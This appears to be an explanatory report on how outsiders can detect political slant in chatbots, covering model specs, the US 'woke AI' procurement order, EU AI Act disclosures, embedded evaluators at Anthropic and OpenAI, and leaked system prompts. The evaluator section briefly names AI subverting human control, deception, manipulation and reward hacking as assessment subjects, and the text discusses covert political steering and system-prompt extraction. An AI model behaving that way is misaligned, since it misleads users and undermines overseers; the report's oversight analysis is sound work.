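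*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revised Spec expects the model to be objective on contested questions but lets it take a side when a user asks. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a business that builds a product on GPT may be able to give it a partisan voice without breaking the Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews an earlier version, which also treated objectivity as a default and included a rule against targeted political manipulation.

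The Spec also limits what a hidden instruction from OpenAI should be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec remains the only source of "root-level" instructions, which have the highest priority. An unpublished prompt should not be able to override them, but it could still change the many defaults below that level.

Claude's constitution puts more weight on character and judgement and less on rules. Under it, Claude should act in ways that people across the political spectrum see as fair and, by default, should not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can also change some of Claude's defaults.

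These documents give outsiders a standard to test chatbots against. For example, GPT-5.5 gave mostly one-sided answers in the Washington Post's test, which is hard to reconcile with a default of objectivity. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec, so a gap of this kind may be a failure of training rather than a hidden policy. Such rulebooks also leave out the details that turn their principles into rewards, such as the political weight in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment.

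### The US order on "woke AI"

The main US federal rules on political slant in chatbots apply to what the government buys. They come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles:

- *Truth-seeking*: the model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
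- *Ideological neutrality*: the model should be nonpartisan, and its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" matters because much of the political lean that researchers measure may be accidental. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in reward models trained only to prefer true statements. If a company's model inherited such a lean, it would not be clear that the company had encoded it intentionally. But the order also has a general requirement that models be neutral, so an agency could still object.

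Vendors can also comply through the order's exception for visible judgements. The order tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing policy, to let vendors disclose ideological judgements through a system prompt, specification, evaluation or similar document. As worded, this would let a vendor sell an agency a model with an openly stated political viewpoint, provided the model also met the truth-seeking principle.

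OMB's director set out the details in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

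A vendor could supply all four without revealing its system prompt or any test of political bias. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the system prompt and for bias test results, including results from paired political prompts. It may also ask about filters, the training steps that affect factual accuracy, and changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. An agency can ask a reseller what prompts or fine-tuning it added, although the reseller may know little about the original model. The guidance tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

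These disclosures go to the agency, and the guidance does not require anyone to publish them. A government buyer may therefore learn more about a model than the public does.

A vendor that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem can lose its contract, and under the order it must then pay for removing the model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises vendors to review the new clauses carefully because of this and other legal risks. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In guidance from May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. OMB's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director extends it.

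The rules do not cover consumer chatbots directly. The order says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, and the guidance does not cover the regulation of AI outside government. It also exempts national security systems, and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences.

### Neutral standard or political pressure?

Supporters of the order can argue that a government has good reason to expect accuracy and nonpartisanship from its tools, as it does from its civil servants. The order gives examples of the failures it is meant to prevent, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders because of how its developer had trained it. Companies are also free to choose their methods under the rules, and disclosure counts as a form of compliance. Someone worried about Musk's influence over Grok could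 use the same neutrality principle to object to a hidden conservative prompt.

The order is less even-handed about what counts as ideology. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and mentions no conservative equivalent. Its neutrality principle gives "DEI" as the example of a dogma. OMB dropped that example when it restated the principle. This makes the standard look more balanced, but the guidance still implements the original order.

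The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The criticism is strongest where people disagree about what is true, because the agency that pays for the model also decides whether its answers are truthful. The America.gov chatbot's shift away from answering questions about past elections illustrates the risk. No public evidence connects that shift to the order, but a vendor that wants to keep its contract has an incentive to avoid disputes with the agency.

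Another critical article, on TechYes, argues that the administration is using government money to push companies towards Trump's talking points in their consumer chatbots too. There is some support for this in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), which quotes Trump encouraging "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

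Whether government pressure changes the answers ordinary users get probably depends on how a company complies. It can write a separate system prompt for government customers and leave the consumer product unchanged. If it changes the rater guidelines or the fine-tuning data instead, everyone may get the retrained model, because training a second one just for the government costs more. Outsiders would struggle to tell this change from a company's own effort to reduce a left lean, since both would move the answers in the same direction.

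### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including those behind consumer chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement applies regardless of who buys the model. It took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

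The European Commission's template for the summary requires companies to list the main public datasets, state whether they used licensed or user data, and name the AI models that generated synthetic text. Larger companies must also list the top 10% of the web domains they collected material from, ranked by the amount of content taken. The summary covers data used in pretraining and fine-tuning, but not documents that a chatbot only retrieves while answering.

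Such a summary could reveal that a company had dropped a major newspaper. If xAI trained a model on text that Grok had rewritten, as Musk proposed, it would probably have to disclose that it used Grok to generate data. But the summary would not show which facts Grok had removed. It also wouldn't show whether a company had repeated every right-leaning document 2.5 times, because the list of domains could be the same either way.

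The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, which regulators can request but the public can't see. It must explain the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, how the company obtained and selected its data, and how it looked for biases. This is much closer to the information needed to trace a political shift to a particular stage of training. Developers of many open-source models are exempt from this requirement but must still publish the public summary.

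The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, seek access to source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires a model to be politically neutral. The closest provision covers "systemic risks" from the most capable models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation of large populations as one of them. The provision might apply to a company that secretly steered voters, but probably not to a mild lean in ordinary answers. A new system prompt could also shift a chatbot's politics without changing the training summary.

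### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outside researchers much better access than the public has. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had started to receive "employee-like access". The team is meant to assess risks and publish its conclusions, even where Anthropic can't release the underlying information.

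METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

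OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. Political steering is not among the stated subjects of any of them:

| Assessor | Main subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by examining models' internal states |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in a large training run, and the systems that monitor models |
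| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, meaning gaming the reward |

These assessments could miss a political slant. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month search by six people for models that undermine their own alignment or the mechanisms that control them. A chatbot that favours one party because its owner trained it to do so is following its owner's wishes, so people looking for disobedient models have no particular reason to flag it.

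Transluce comes closest, since its work covers tests for manipulation. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not mention politics, and the pilot lasts only six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. With this access, a researcher could trace a chatbot's political stance to a stage of training. The companies would only need to include political opinions in an assessor's task and allow enough time for the work.

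Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

### Leaks and former staff

Leaks reveal some of what owners don't disclose, especially system prompts. The model receives its prompt in every conversation, so any user may be able to extract it. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes instructions for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. Readers can compare the leaked Grok text with xAI's official files, but they may have no official version of the ChatGPT and Gemini prompts to check the leaks against.

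Users can't extract information about the other methods in the same way, because the chatbot doesn't normally receive the weights used to rank its search results, the reward weights from its training or a list of its pretraining texts. Evidence about these has to come from documents or from people who worked on the system.

Rating guidelines are harder to keep secret when many people work from them, as Business Insider's report on xAI's tutor documents showed. If a company replaces its raters with AI graders, far fewer people need to see the guidelines, so a leak is less likely.

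Former employees can explain why a company made a change, which neither a leaked prompt nor a black-box audit can establish. But they may know only part of the system, have a grievance or be unable to share documents. Their accounts are most useful when they lead to something others can check, such as a dated instruction whose effect testers can reproduce. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
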